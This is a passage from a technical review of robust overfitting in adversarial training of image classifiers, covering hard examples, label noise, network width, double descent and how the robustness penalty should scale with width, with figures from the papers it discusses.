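Hard images might do harm because their labels are too certain. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. If a photograph of a cat already looks somewhat like a dog, an attack may push it further towards "dog", yet the label still gives "cat" a probability of 1. Dong and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from memorising such labels.

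They offer two observations in support. Robust overfitting did not occur in their runs with small perturbation budgets, where the attacked image stays close to the original and the label still fits. The images with high losses were also largely the same in two separately trained networks (rank correlation 0.85), which suggests that the problem lies in the data. Both observations fit the hard-example explanation equally well.

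Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. This lets the network's prediction for an image stay uncertain instead of eventually matching the one-hot label. On a ResNet-18, it raised the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6% and reduced the drop between the best and final checkpoints from 5.9 points to 1.0.

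*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines label noise as the mismatch between the label assigned to an attacked image and the true distribution of labels for such images. This noise arises even if every label in the original dataset is correct. The paper proposes replacing the assigned labels with adjusted versions of a model's predicted probabilities, and reports that this can reduce robust overfitting.

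Wrong labels in the original dataset are a separate problem, but they also reduce robustness more than clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) shows this by assigning random labels to some training images. As the share of random labels grew, error under attack rose sharply, while clean error rose much more slowly.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to smooth labels in proportion to an image's difficulty, moving more probability from the correct class to the others when the image is harder. They compared this with uniform smoothing, keeping the average amount about the same. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under A³ was 51.8% with ordinary PGD training, 52.0% with uniform smoothing and 54.0% with proportional smoothing. Overconfident labels thus seem to be harmful mainly on hard images. Removing the hardest 10% of images gave 52.6%, less than keeping them with softer labels, so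 the network can still learn something about robustness from hard images.

### Where the explanations conflict

Part of the disagreement between the hard-example and small-loss explanations is about terminology. An image's difficulty describes its history over a whole run, while its loss is measured at one moment, so the same image can be both a hard example and a small-loss example. Its loss may, for instance, be 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.4 after the learning rate falls. Yu and colleagues hold images like this, whose loss becomes small only late in training, mainly responsible for robust overfitting.

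A small training loss alone cannot cause robust overfitting, because Liu and colleagues' network fitted the 10,000 easiest images without any fall in robust test accuracy. Both groups' results are consistent with the idea that the harm comes from images the network can fit only at a lower learning rate.

The findings on the images with the largest losses still conflict. Yu and colleagues found that removing large-loss images at epoch 100 did not prevent the drop, as it should have if the hardest images were the whole cause. Lee and colleagues' figures also suggest that other images contribute. Without the hardest 5,000 images, their network ended at 48.8%, below the 51.8% that they report for ordinary training in the runs where they removed 10,000 images. Moderately hard images may account for the rest of the drop.

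Dong and colleagues, however, almost eliminated the drop with Co-teaching, a method for noisy labels in which two networks choose training images for each other, normally those with small losses. The drop under ten-step PGD was 0.8 points, compared with 7.7 for ordinary training. Co-teaching differs from Yu and colleagues' experiment in which large-loss images it excludes and when, so neither result disproves the other. None of these papers reports the cleaner test of sorting the images at epoch 100 by both past difficulty and current loss, then removing equal numbers from each group.

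The label explanation is easier to reconcile with the others, since it would explain why the images that the network fits late in training do harm. The success of temporal ensembling does not prove this explanation, because any method that stops the network from becoming confident also keeps losses from becoming small.

### Consequences for width and data

If hard examples cause robust overfitting, the same images should cause it in a wider network, because the difficulty ranking barely changes between networks. A wider network could fit more of them, which should increase the robust generalisation gap and perhaps the best-to-final drop. The same follows from the small-loss explanation. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* suggests that width may also help, because noisy labels make the learned classifier vary more from one training set to another, and a larger network may reduce this variance.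 The paper also describes robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time, so robust test error should fall again if training continues long enough.

Liu and colleagues derive a bound that also favours larger networks. To fit *n* training images under attack, a network's output must be able to change at a rate of at least roughly

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b}}$$

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Here *m* is the number of input values, *b* is the number of parameters, and γ increases with the difficulty of the images, the budget and the closeness of the fit. A steep function is easier to attack. Since *b* grows roughly with the square of the width factor, doubling the width halves the minimum steepness. Nothing guarantees that training will find a function anywhere near the minimum, however.

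The same bound rises with the number of images if the network fits them equally closely. More data need not reduce robustness, however, because a network usually fits a larger training set less closely. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of training set size directly by starting with the easiest images and adding harder ones. The larger sets improved robust test accuracy only with early stopping. If noisy labels do harm by increasing variance, more images should also help because errors in individual labels would partly cancel out.

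Yu and colleagues' results provide a rough check on the expected effect of network size. The best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 3 to 4 points higher for a WRN-34-10 than for a ResNet-18 on each of three datasets, though the WRN-34-10 is deeper as well as wider. With the larger network, the drop from best to final robust accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (5.9 to 6.0 points), grew on SVHN (4.7 to 5.6) and shrank on CIFAR-100 (5.2 to 3.9).

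## Widening the network while the data stay fixed

Multiplying the channels of one architecture while keeping the training images the same isolates the effect of width better than comparing a ResNet-18 with a WRN-34-10. In such experiments, wider networks are mostly more robust, but the effect of width on overfitting depends on how overfitting is measured.

### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units, and they kept doubling all three numbers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

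Even small networks could become accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but under PGD training they ended up assigning every image to the same class. The min-max objective explains why. An attack cannot change an output that ignores the image, so a network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. A network that classifies clean digits well but is confidently wrong under attack has a higher loss.

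Larger networks had lower loss on the attacked images they were trained on. Doubling the width four times gives 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, the size of the paper's main MNIST network. That network classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the early failures to a lack of capacity. Size matters, since it was all they changed, but it may not be the only cause. Dong and colleagues found in experiments with random labels that PGD training can also fail on a network that is large enough, and that a gentler start can fix this. A small network might therefore fit more attacked images than these results suggest. The falling loss was also measured on training images, so it does not show that wider networks do better on new ones.

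*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an earlier study, measured robustness more directly. It varied the number of filters in Inception v3, an image classifier, from half to twice the usual number. Without adversarial training, networks were most robust at an intermediate size, but adversarially trained networks kept gaining robustness as they grew, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. The largest networks the researchers could train were still too small to show where this improvement ends.

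### From width factor 10 to 20

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with different width factors on CIFAR-10, using the same training settings for each. The widest had a width factor of 20, the most their hardware could handle. The table compares it with the usual width factor of 10. Errors are in per cent and the drop is in percentage points. The parameter count for width 20 is estimated from the square of the width factor.

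| Width factor | Parameters | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 million | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | about 146 million | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

Doubling the width lowered the best error by 1.4 points and the final error by 2.6, so the best-to-final drop shrank by 1.2 points.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with early stopping, and its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points. By that standard, the improvement at the best checkpoint is too large to be due to chance. The smaller drop is less certain because it also depends on the final error, which fluctuated by about 0.4 points from epoch to epoch at width 10.

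Early stopping improved robustness much more than widening the network did. At width 10, early stopping lowered robust error by 8.2 points, while doubling the width lowered it by 1.4. The widest network, when trained to the end, was less robust than the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18, which had a robust error of 46.7%.

### What happens to the gap

The robust generalisation gap is harder to compare across widths, because Rice and colleagues plot robust training error without giving the values. The gap is robust test error minus robust training error, so it cannot exceed the test error. At the end of training, it was therefore at most 51.4 percentage points at width 10 and 48.8 at width 20.

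The gap also widened late in training. At every width, the final network had a lower robust training error and a higher test error than the best checkpoint. The gap must therefore have grown by more than the drop, so by more than 8.2 points at width 10 and more than 7.0 at width 20.

Robust test accuracy rose by 2.6 points from width 10 to width 20, so the final gap between robust training and test accuracy grew only if robust training accuracy rose by more than that.

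Over a wider range of network sizes, the gap between robust training error and robust test error can grow and then shrink. A network that puts every image in the same class is right about 10% of the time on both training and test images, so it has no gap. A gap opens as networks become able to fit attacked training images. Once a network fits all of them, which is called robust interpolation, the gap equals the robust test error. More width can then change the gap only by changing the test error, so the gap shrinks if wider networks generalise better.

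### Double descent

In Rice and colleagues' sweep, the final robust test error fell at first as width increased, rose to a local peak at a width factor of 5, and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent, and it also occurs in ordinary training.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, explain it in terms of how many examples a training procedure can fit. They define the effective model complexity of a procedure *T* as

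$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \tau\,\}$$

where τ is a small tolerance, in practice 10%. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number. Their hypothesis is that raising it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two numbers are about equal, raising it may make test error better or worse.

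One suggested explanation is that a network just large enough to fit its training set has essentially only one way of doing so. If some labels are wrong, fitting them distorts everything else the network has learned. A much larger network can fit the training set in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without much damage elsewhere. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

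Nakkiran and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ResNet-18s of different widths, training them for 4,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off around the critical size, but it peaked clearly when they made some labels wrong. In adversarial training, robust test error had a prominent peak even without wrong labels. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attacks create label noise, which could account for this peak.

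The position of the bump is more puzzling. In ordinary training, the bump comes where networks can only just fit the training set. Rice and colleagues found the bump in adversarial training well before robust interpolation, when the network still misclassified attacked training images.

Perhaps the relevant threshold is the ability to fit the clean images. At a width factor of 5, the network has about 9 million parameters, slightly fewer than a ResNet-18. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) report that a ResNet-18 ended PGD training with 98.9% accuracy on clean training images but only 82.5% on attacked ones. So a network of about this size can fit nearly all the clean images while still falling well short of fitting the attacked ones. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two architectures differ.

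The curve can be calculated in the simpler case of linear regression. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) finds that double descent persists under adversarial training and that the interpolation threshold moves with the perturbation budget. These calculations are for error on clean data, so they do not show where a peak in robust error should be.

### Width and training time have different effects

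If width and training time both raise effective model complexity, they should have similar effects. Under this hypothesis, a sufficiently wide network trained for long enough should eventually overcome any overfitting, and early stopping should help only near the critical size.

Rice and colleagues, however, found that longer training raised robust test error at every width, while greater width eventually lowered it. They conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. But their runs lasted 200 epochs, compared with 4,000 for Nakkiran and colleagues, so the results do not rule out a second descent much later in training.

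The drop must have grown where the final error was rising towards the bump, because the best checkpoint's error kept falling as width increased. But the drop shrank between widths 10 and 20, so it seems to be largest at some intermediate width, although exactly where is unclear.

If the drop rises and then falls with network size, the result of comparing two networks depends on which sizes are chosen, which may help to explain why such comparisons disagree. With SGD, Yan and colleagues found a larger drop for a WRN-34-10 than for a ResNet-18, while Yu and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES on its original 100-epoch schedule, a Wide ResNet overfitted but a ResNet-18 did not. They attribute the ResNet-18's result partly to the short schedule and partly to the network's smaller capacity.

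### The bump depends on the activation function

Singla and colleagues found that a small change to the network can remove the bump. Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. A smoother alternative is

$$f(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$$

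where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its curvature is proportional to β, and as β grows, the function approaches ReLU. With β = 1, it is called SiLU.

They first varied β on a ResNet-18, so the number of parameters stayed the same. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training (in per cent) and the gap (in percentage points).

| β | Robust train | Robust test | Gap |
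|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 89.2 | 50.6 | 38.6 |

The gap between robust training and test accuracy grew from under 2 points to nearly 39, yet robust test accuracy rose by more than 5 points. Here a larger gap went with a better network because robust accuracy improved on both sets of images, but much more on the training images. The number of parameters alone is also a poor predictor of the gap, which varied this much among networks of the same size.

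Singla and colleagues then trained Wide ResNets of different widths with ReLU and SiLU. With ReLU, they saw the same double descent as Rice and colleagues, but with SiLU, robust test error fell steadily as the networks became wider. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, which has roughly 14 times as many parameters. SiLU's advantage disappeared among the widest networks.

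These results are averages over the last three epochs, so they describe networks that have had time to overfit. On the ResNet-18, SiLU almost removed the drop in robust accuracy, but the checkpoint chosen on held-out images reached only 49.4% with SiLU, compared with 51.1% with ReLU. Much of SiLU's advantage at moderate widths may therefore come from avoiding late overfitting. Smoothness itself may still help a little, since Gowal and colleagues always used early stopping and found SiLU 0.8 points better than ReLU on a WRN-28-10.

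### Does the improvement level off?

Gowal and colleagues trained some of the largest networks of the time on CIFAR-10. They chose each checkpoint by its robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images, so their results show robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, not how far it fell afterwards. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained without extra images. The improved recipe combines TRADES, SiLU and weight averaging, which means evaluating the network with a running average of its weights instead of the latest ones.

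| Recipe | Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 50.8 |
| Plain PGD training | WRN-34-20 | 186 million | 52.9 |
| Improved recipe | WRN-34-20 | 186 million | 56.9 |
| Improved recipe | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 57.2 |

The last step, from 186 to 267 million parameters, added only 0.3 points, but it was less than one doubling, so the small gain may not indicate a plateau. The gain per doubling of the parameters was about 0.9 points with plain training and 0.7 with the improved recipe. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoints also improved by 0.7 points per doubling between widths 10 and 20.

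These rates are too similar to show a slowdown, given run-to-run variation of about 0.2 points. However, each additional point of robust accuracy requires more than twice as many parameters, so the gain per added parameter shrinks. Gowal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and they name no size at which the improvement stops.

For a given number of parameters, adding layers may improve robustness more than adding channels. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 have about the same number of parameters and each took about five hours to train, but the WRN-46-15, which is deeper and narrower, was 0.96 points more robust. With extra images, the difference was 0.66 points. Gowal and colleagues also cite Xie and Yuille, who scaled a ResNet to 638 layers on ImageNet and likewise found that greater capacity improved robustness.

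Rice and colleagues used the same training settings for every network. A wider network may need a stronger robustness penalty, and if so, their sweep understates the benefit of width.

Recent work still treats model size as important. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes robust accuracy as much more sensitive to capacity and architecture than clean accuracy. *GRAPE* (2026) agrees that larger models are often more robust but argues that capacity has more than one dimension. It starts with a small network and adds hidden units during training to test whether this produces a more compact robust network for the same amount of computation.

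### A 2026 experiment on 1,000 digits

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) reports that greater width did not sharply widen the gap between training and test accuracy. Chu ran the experiment to check a theoretical bound on the effect of attacks, which does not grow with width. The experiment used 1,000 MNIST training images and a network with the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST network. Chu varied the width of the large fully connected layer, using 512 units, 1,024 units and a third width that the paper prints as 512 again, evidently by mistake. Chu averaged the gap over ten runs for each perturbation budget.

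The result contradicts the idea that more parameters always mean a larger gap, but it is consistent with Rice and colleagues' sweep, where the upper limit on the gap was lower at width 20 than at width 10. All of Chu's networks could probably fit the 1,000 digits, because even the narrowest had far more weights than training images. If so, extra units would have had little left to memorise, and the gap could change only through test accuracy.

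The experiment is much weaker evidence about robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Digits are easier to classify than photographs, and the widths covered a much smaller range than in Rice and colleagues' sweep. Chu also trained with a one-step attack, which can leave a network with no resistance to PGD at large budgets. The paper does not specify whether accuracies are for clean or attacked images, and it reports neither the best-to-final drop nor test accuracy by width. A stable gap could therefore mean that wider networks learned nothing more, or that they improved equally on training and test digits.

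## Why a wider network needs a stronger robustness penalty

The width sweeps described so far used the same β, the weight on the robustness penalty, at every width. Researchers often tuned β on a small network and reused the value on a large one, because adversarial training of wide networks is slow. Wu and colleagues found that reusing the value puts the wide network at a disadvantage.

In 34-layer Wide ResNets trained with TRADES and the usual β of 6, the network with a width factor of 10 had a lower training loss on clean images than the one with a width factor of 1, but a larger robustness penalty.

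### Correct images and stable images

An image is robust if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class:

$$\text{robust} = \text{correct} \cap \text{stable}$$

Wu and colleagues call the share of stable images the perturbation stability. This measure doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, so a network that puts every image in the same class is perfectly stable.

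Their averages for TRADES at β = 6 imply the following breakdown of the test images, in per cent.

| Width factor | Correct and stable (robust) | Correct but unstable | Wrong but stable | Wrong and unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 28.5 | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 30.7 | 13.1 | 2.0 |

Perturbation stability, the sum of the second and fourth columns, fell from 69.3% at width 1 to 67.3% at width 10. Robust accuracy still rose by more than 6 points, because far fewer images were stable but misclassified. Among correctly classified images, the share that was also stable rose slightly, from 63% to 64%. So a fall in perturbation stability does not by itself mean that a network's correct predictions have become easier to attack.

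The stability measurement may also favour narrow networks. PGD normally raises the loss on the correct label. When an image is already misclassified, this pushes the prediction further from that label instead of searching for any change of class. If the stability test used this attack, it would overstate the stability of misclassified images, and narrow networks misclassify more images.

Perturbation stability also helps describe robust overfitting. It declined as training went on, and Wu and colleagues attribute the late fall in robust accuracy mainly to this decline, since clean accuracy did not fall at the same time. Clean accuracy did not fall in Rice and colleagues' runs either.

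### The best penalty at each width

The main experiment varied both network width and the robustness penalty on CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 100 epochs, and Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate after every epoch from the 75th on to prevent overfitting. The results therefore involve little late overfitting and cannot show how the penalty affects the drop from best to final robust accuracy. All figures are percentages measured under a 20-step PGD attack and averaged over three runs.

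| Method | β | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 | Stable, width 1 | Stable, width 5 | Stable, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 | 69.33 | 68.27 | 67.25 |
| TRADES | 9 | **48.01** | 55.34 | 55.29 | 71.92 | 70.66 | 69.08 |
| TRADES | 12 | 47.87 | **55.61** | 55.98 | 73.33 | 72.00 | 70.18 |
| TRADES | 15 | 47.15 | 55.49 | 55.96 | 73.79 | 72.87 | 70.87 |
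| TRADES | 18 | 47.02 | 55.43 | **56.43** | 74.63 | 73.77 | 72.04 |
| TRADES | 21 | 46.26 | 55.31 | 56.07 | 75.17 | 74.15 | 72.11 |
| PGD training | 1.00 | 47.99 | 50.87 | 50.12 | 66.48 | 62.23 | 61.62 |
| PGD training | 1.25 | **49.24** | 53.10 | 51.97 | 70.34 | 65.24 | 62.94 |
| PGD training | 1.50 | 49.11 | 54.15 | 53.25 | 72.10 | 66.65 | 64.51 |
| PGD training | 1.75 | 48.32 | **54.36** | 53.65 | 72.43 | 67.31 | 65.67 |
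| PGD training | 2.00 | 47.44 | 54.10 | **55.78** | 72.73 | 67.53 | 65.71 |

With TRADES at β = 6, doubling the width from 5 to 10 seems to lower robust accuracy slightly, from 54.45% to 54.18%. With the best penalty β for each width, the wider network is more robust, at 56.43% compared with 55.61%. The best β rises from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network widens. Tuning β raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points at width 1 and by 2.25 points at width 10, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

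In every row, the wider network is less stable, and a larger penalty increases stability at every width. A wide network starts with higher clean accuracy, so it can lose some of that accuracy to become more stable and still have higher robust accuracy overall. A narrow network loses too many correct predictions for the added stability to make up for them.

For PGD training, where the ordinary β is 1, the best value again rises with width, from 1.25 to 1.75 to 2.00, and the gain in robust accuracy at width 10 is larger, from 50.12% to 55.78%. However, much of this gain comes from the last step, from β = 1.75 to β = 2.00. That step looks odd because robust accuracy rises by 2.1 points although stability rises by only 0.04 and clean accuracy falls by 0.1. Without the width 10 result at β = 2.00, width 5 would beat width 10 at every penalty. Since 2.00 was the largest value tested, the best penalty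 for the widest network could be higher.

The apparent harm from width at β = 6 is also weak evidence. The difference between widths 5 and 10 is smaller than the variation between runs at width 10 (0.39 points), and it depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues also tested the networks with FAB and Square Attack, two components of AutoAttack, and with C&W, which replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between classes. Under all three attacks, width 10 was already 0.6 to 0.9 points better than width 5 at β = 6.

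The stronger penalty also helps under these attacks, but less than under PGD, so testing with PGD alone exaggerates the benefit. In this comparison, raising β from 6 to 18 at width 10 gained 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB, 0.6 under C&W and 0.4 under Square Attack.

The best value of β depends on more than width. On CIFAR-100, a β of 18 was again best for the widest network and raised its robust accuracy from 30.5% to 33.0%. The best value was 12 for a wide DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. It was also 12 for a WRN-34-10 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a technique related to SAM, where the gain over β = 6 was only 0.3 points.

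Doubling the width of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, with one-step adversarial training and a fixed penalty, lowered stability from 72.3% to 70.1% but raised robust accuracy from 38.3% to 51.7%. A wider network can therefore be much more robust even if it is less stable and the penalty is not retuned.

### Adjusting the penalty to the width

Trying six values of the penalty strength β on a wide network means training it six times. Wu and colleagues instead propose width-adjusted regularisation, which does the search on a thin network and transfers a ratio to the wide one rather than β itself. The ratio compares the clean loss with how much the attack increases it.

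1. Train a thin network with several values of β and keep the best. With a width factor of 0.5, this was 6.
2. Record the ratio ζ at the end of that run. It was 30, so the attack added one thirtieth of the clean loss.
3. Start training the wide network with β = 0, and measure the same ratio at each step.
4. Move β up if the ratio is below ζ and down if it is above, then update the network's weights with the new β.

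The rule for the last step is

$$\beta_t = \max\Big(\beta_{t-1} + 0.1\,\big(\zeta - \tfrac{\ell_{\text{clean}}}{\ell_{\text{increase}}}\big),\; 0\Big)$$

Suppose the clean loss is 0.60 and the attack increases it by 0.03. The ratio of clean loss to this increase is 20, so β rises by 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1. A wide network tends to have a lower clean loss and a larger increase under attack. Both reduce the ratio, so the rule keeps raising β until the increase shrinks.

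The method gave penalties of 9.1, 14.4 and 16.4 for widths 1, 5 and 10, close to the values found by hand. Robust accuracy was within 0.05 points of that of the hand-tuned networks at each width. For width 10, the procedure took 50 GPU hours, including 18 on the thin network, compared with 192 for six full runs. The assumption that the best ratio stays the same across widths has no theoretical basis, but it held for these three networks.

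Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size. The two also differ in their learning-rate schedules, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

### What the gradient lemma proves

Wu and colleagues use the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the image changes, to explain why wide networks are less stable. The largest value this gradient reaches near an image is called the local Lipschitz constant. If the gradient never exceeds *K* within the budget ε, an attack can raise the loss by at most ε*K*.

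Their lemma concerns a fully connected ReLU network with *H* layers of *m* units. With high probability,

$$\|\nabla_x L(f(x'), y)\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH})$$

for every *x*′ within a small distance of *x*. The bound doubles when the width quadruples. They conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable, but an upper bound cannot establish this. If one person has at most £100 and another at most £200, the second may still be the poorer. To show that wide networks have larger gradients, one would need a lower bound that grows with width.

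The set-up comes from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Hidden weights start as random numbers with variance 2/*m*, output weights start with variance 1, and training moves each layer only slightly from its start. In such a network, the gradient of the output is a product:

$$a^\top D_H W_H \cdots D_1 W_1$$

Here *a* holds the output weights, each *W* holds one layer's weights, and each *D* marks which ReLU units are active. The typical size of this product at the start of training can be worked out from right to left in the network, beginning at the output:

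- The vector *a* has *m* entries of typical size 1, so its squared length is about *m*.
- At each hidden layer, inactive units remove about half the squared length, and the weights double what remains, so it stays near *m*.
- The first layer connects to only *d* input values instead of *m* units, which reduces the squared length to about *d*.

The typical gradient therefore has a length of about √*d* at any width. The lemma still holds, since it assumes that *m* is at least *d*, but its bound allows for an unlucky alignment between the layers that random weights rarely produce.

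Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (2023), prove a more general version. In very wide random networks, each entry of the input gradient follows a bell curve whose variance depends on depth and the number of inputs but not on width. They sampled 10,000 networks with 5,000 units per layer, and the measured distribution matched the prediction.

Wu and colleagues also measured gradients during TRADES training on CIFAR-10, recording the largest from the attack's ten steps. Wider networks generally had larger gradients. This is better evidence than the lemma because it comes from trained convolutional networks and the usual per-pixel budget. It supports the claim that wider networks are locally steeper at a fixed penalty, though it does not test whether steepness grows as the square root of width. Since random networks show no such growth, the difference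 probably develops during training, perhaps because a wider network fits the images more closely.

However, larger gradients do not necessarily mean less stable predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes their Lipschitz constant but not the network's predictions. A more confident network can therefore have larger gradients without its decision boundary being any closer to the images. This scaling does not affect the falling stability in the width-by-penalty table, which is measured by counting actual changes of class.

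### Where the extra width goes

A width factor widens every part of a network together. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) varied the width of each of the three stages of a WRN-34-10 separately, using plain PGD training. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robust accuracy, but narrowing the last stage raised it. With width factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network reached 55.0% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with about 52% for the standard network, which has more than twice as many parameters.

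They then scaled this shape up and down.

| Width factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 million | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 million | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 million | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 88.1 | 55.4 |

When the network's shape and the penalty were both fixed, greater width never lowered robust accuracy, although the gains were almost zero at the largest widths. Some of the harm that Wu and colleagues saw at a fixed penalty may therefore come from widening the last stage. Huang and colleagues present their narrower last stage as an alternative to the stronger penalty.

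Their measurements also show that Lipschitz constants do not fully explain robustness. The upper bound they derive grows with the width of any layer, which suggests that narrowing any stage should help. But narrowing the first stage did not reduce the whole network's measured Lipschitz constant. Narrowing the second stage reduced it but did not improve stability or robust accuracy. Only narrowing the last stage improved all three.

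The new shape did not consistently reduce overfitting. Huang and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare the largest network in the table with a standard one of similar size. With plain PGD training, the largest network's best checkpoint reached 50.0% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for the standard network, and both lost slightly more than 3 points between the best and final checkpoints. With TRADES, the largest network's best checkpoint reached 53.5%, compared with 51.8%, and its drop was 0.8 points smaller.

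A larger search supports the result about the last stage. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adversarially trained networks with all 512 combinations of eight widths in three stages, and found the best trade-off between robustness and computation when the width factors had a ratio of about 2 : 2.5 : 1. It also found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation. *Robust Principles* (2023) extends this to networks with four stages. The most robust of these had an average ratio of channels to blocks between 7.5 and 13.5, well below the 32 of a standard ResNet-50.

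### Initialisation and later results

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to resolve the conflict between theories in which width helps and theories in which it hurts. They also use the term perturbation stability, but to mean how much the output changes under a small random perturbation, so a larger value means a less robust network.

For a network of *L* layers with *m* units each and *o* outputs, started in the way that the lemma assumes, they bound this change per unit of perturbation by a quantity of order

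$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{o}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + 1$$

The square root makes the bound rise at small widths, and the exponential then brings it down towards a constant. Ignoring the constants that such bounds leave out, the formula peaks at *m* = *L*³/2, or 500 units for a ten-layer network. This is also an upper bound, and because it levels off, it can rule out unlimited growth. An upper bound that keeps rising would not prove that growth is unlimited.

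The effects of width and depth on robustness depend on the initial weights. With the three usual initialisations, the weights of a wide network hardly move in training, and increasing the width first hurts robustness and then helps it. If the initial weights are much smaller, they move a lot, and for two-layer networks the bound falls steadily as width increases. The choice among the usual three mainly changes the effect of depth. Greater depth helps with LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller weights than the other two, and hurts with the others.

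Zhu and colleagues found the same patterns in fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384. But they used ordinary training and random perturbations, so their results do not show whether a wide network needs a larger penalty under adversarial training. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also links robustness to the initial weights. It also reports that more epochs can improve clean performance while reducing robustness. Stability similarly declined during training in Wu and colleagues' runs.

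Kumano and colleagues analyse only the early phase of adversarial training. In their model, a network of depth *L* and width *N* has a capacity of order *L* − *tL*²/*N* after *t* steps. Capacity therefore falls as training proceeds, and doubling the width halves the rate of loss. In their experiments with full training, width also strongly affected robustness.

In other measurements, steepness does not always grow with width. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) and *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), estimates of the Lipschitz constant follow a double descent as networks grow. Von Berg and colleagues measured the average distance from an image to the decision boundary in networks that fitted at least 99% of their training images. On CIFAR-10, this distance increased with width in both fully connected and convolutional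 networks.

That looks like the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result, but von Berg and colleagues used no adversarial training, so no penalty was competing with the clean loss. They also held the fit to the training images nearly constant, whereas at a fixed β a wider network trades stability for a better fit to the clean images.

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues among the works that found wider networks more robust, which is accurate for their tuned networks. It studies how wide a network must be for some choice of weights to fit any training set robustly. Whether training finds such weights is a separate question, and the answer may depend on when training stops. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) analyses regression with infinitely wide networks, again assuming that the weights barely move. With early stopping, these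 networks' error under attack shrinks with more data as fast as any method can achieve. By contrast, error under attack grows without limit for the smoothest function that fits every training point exactly.

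## How many examples robust learning needs

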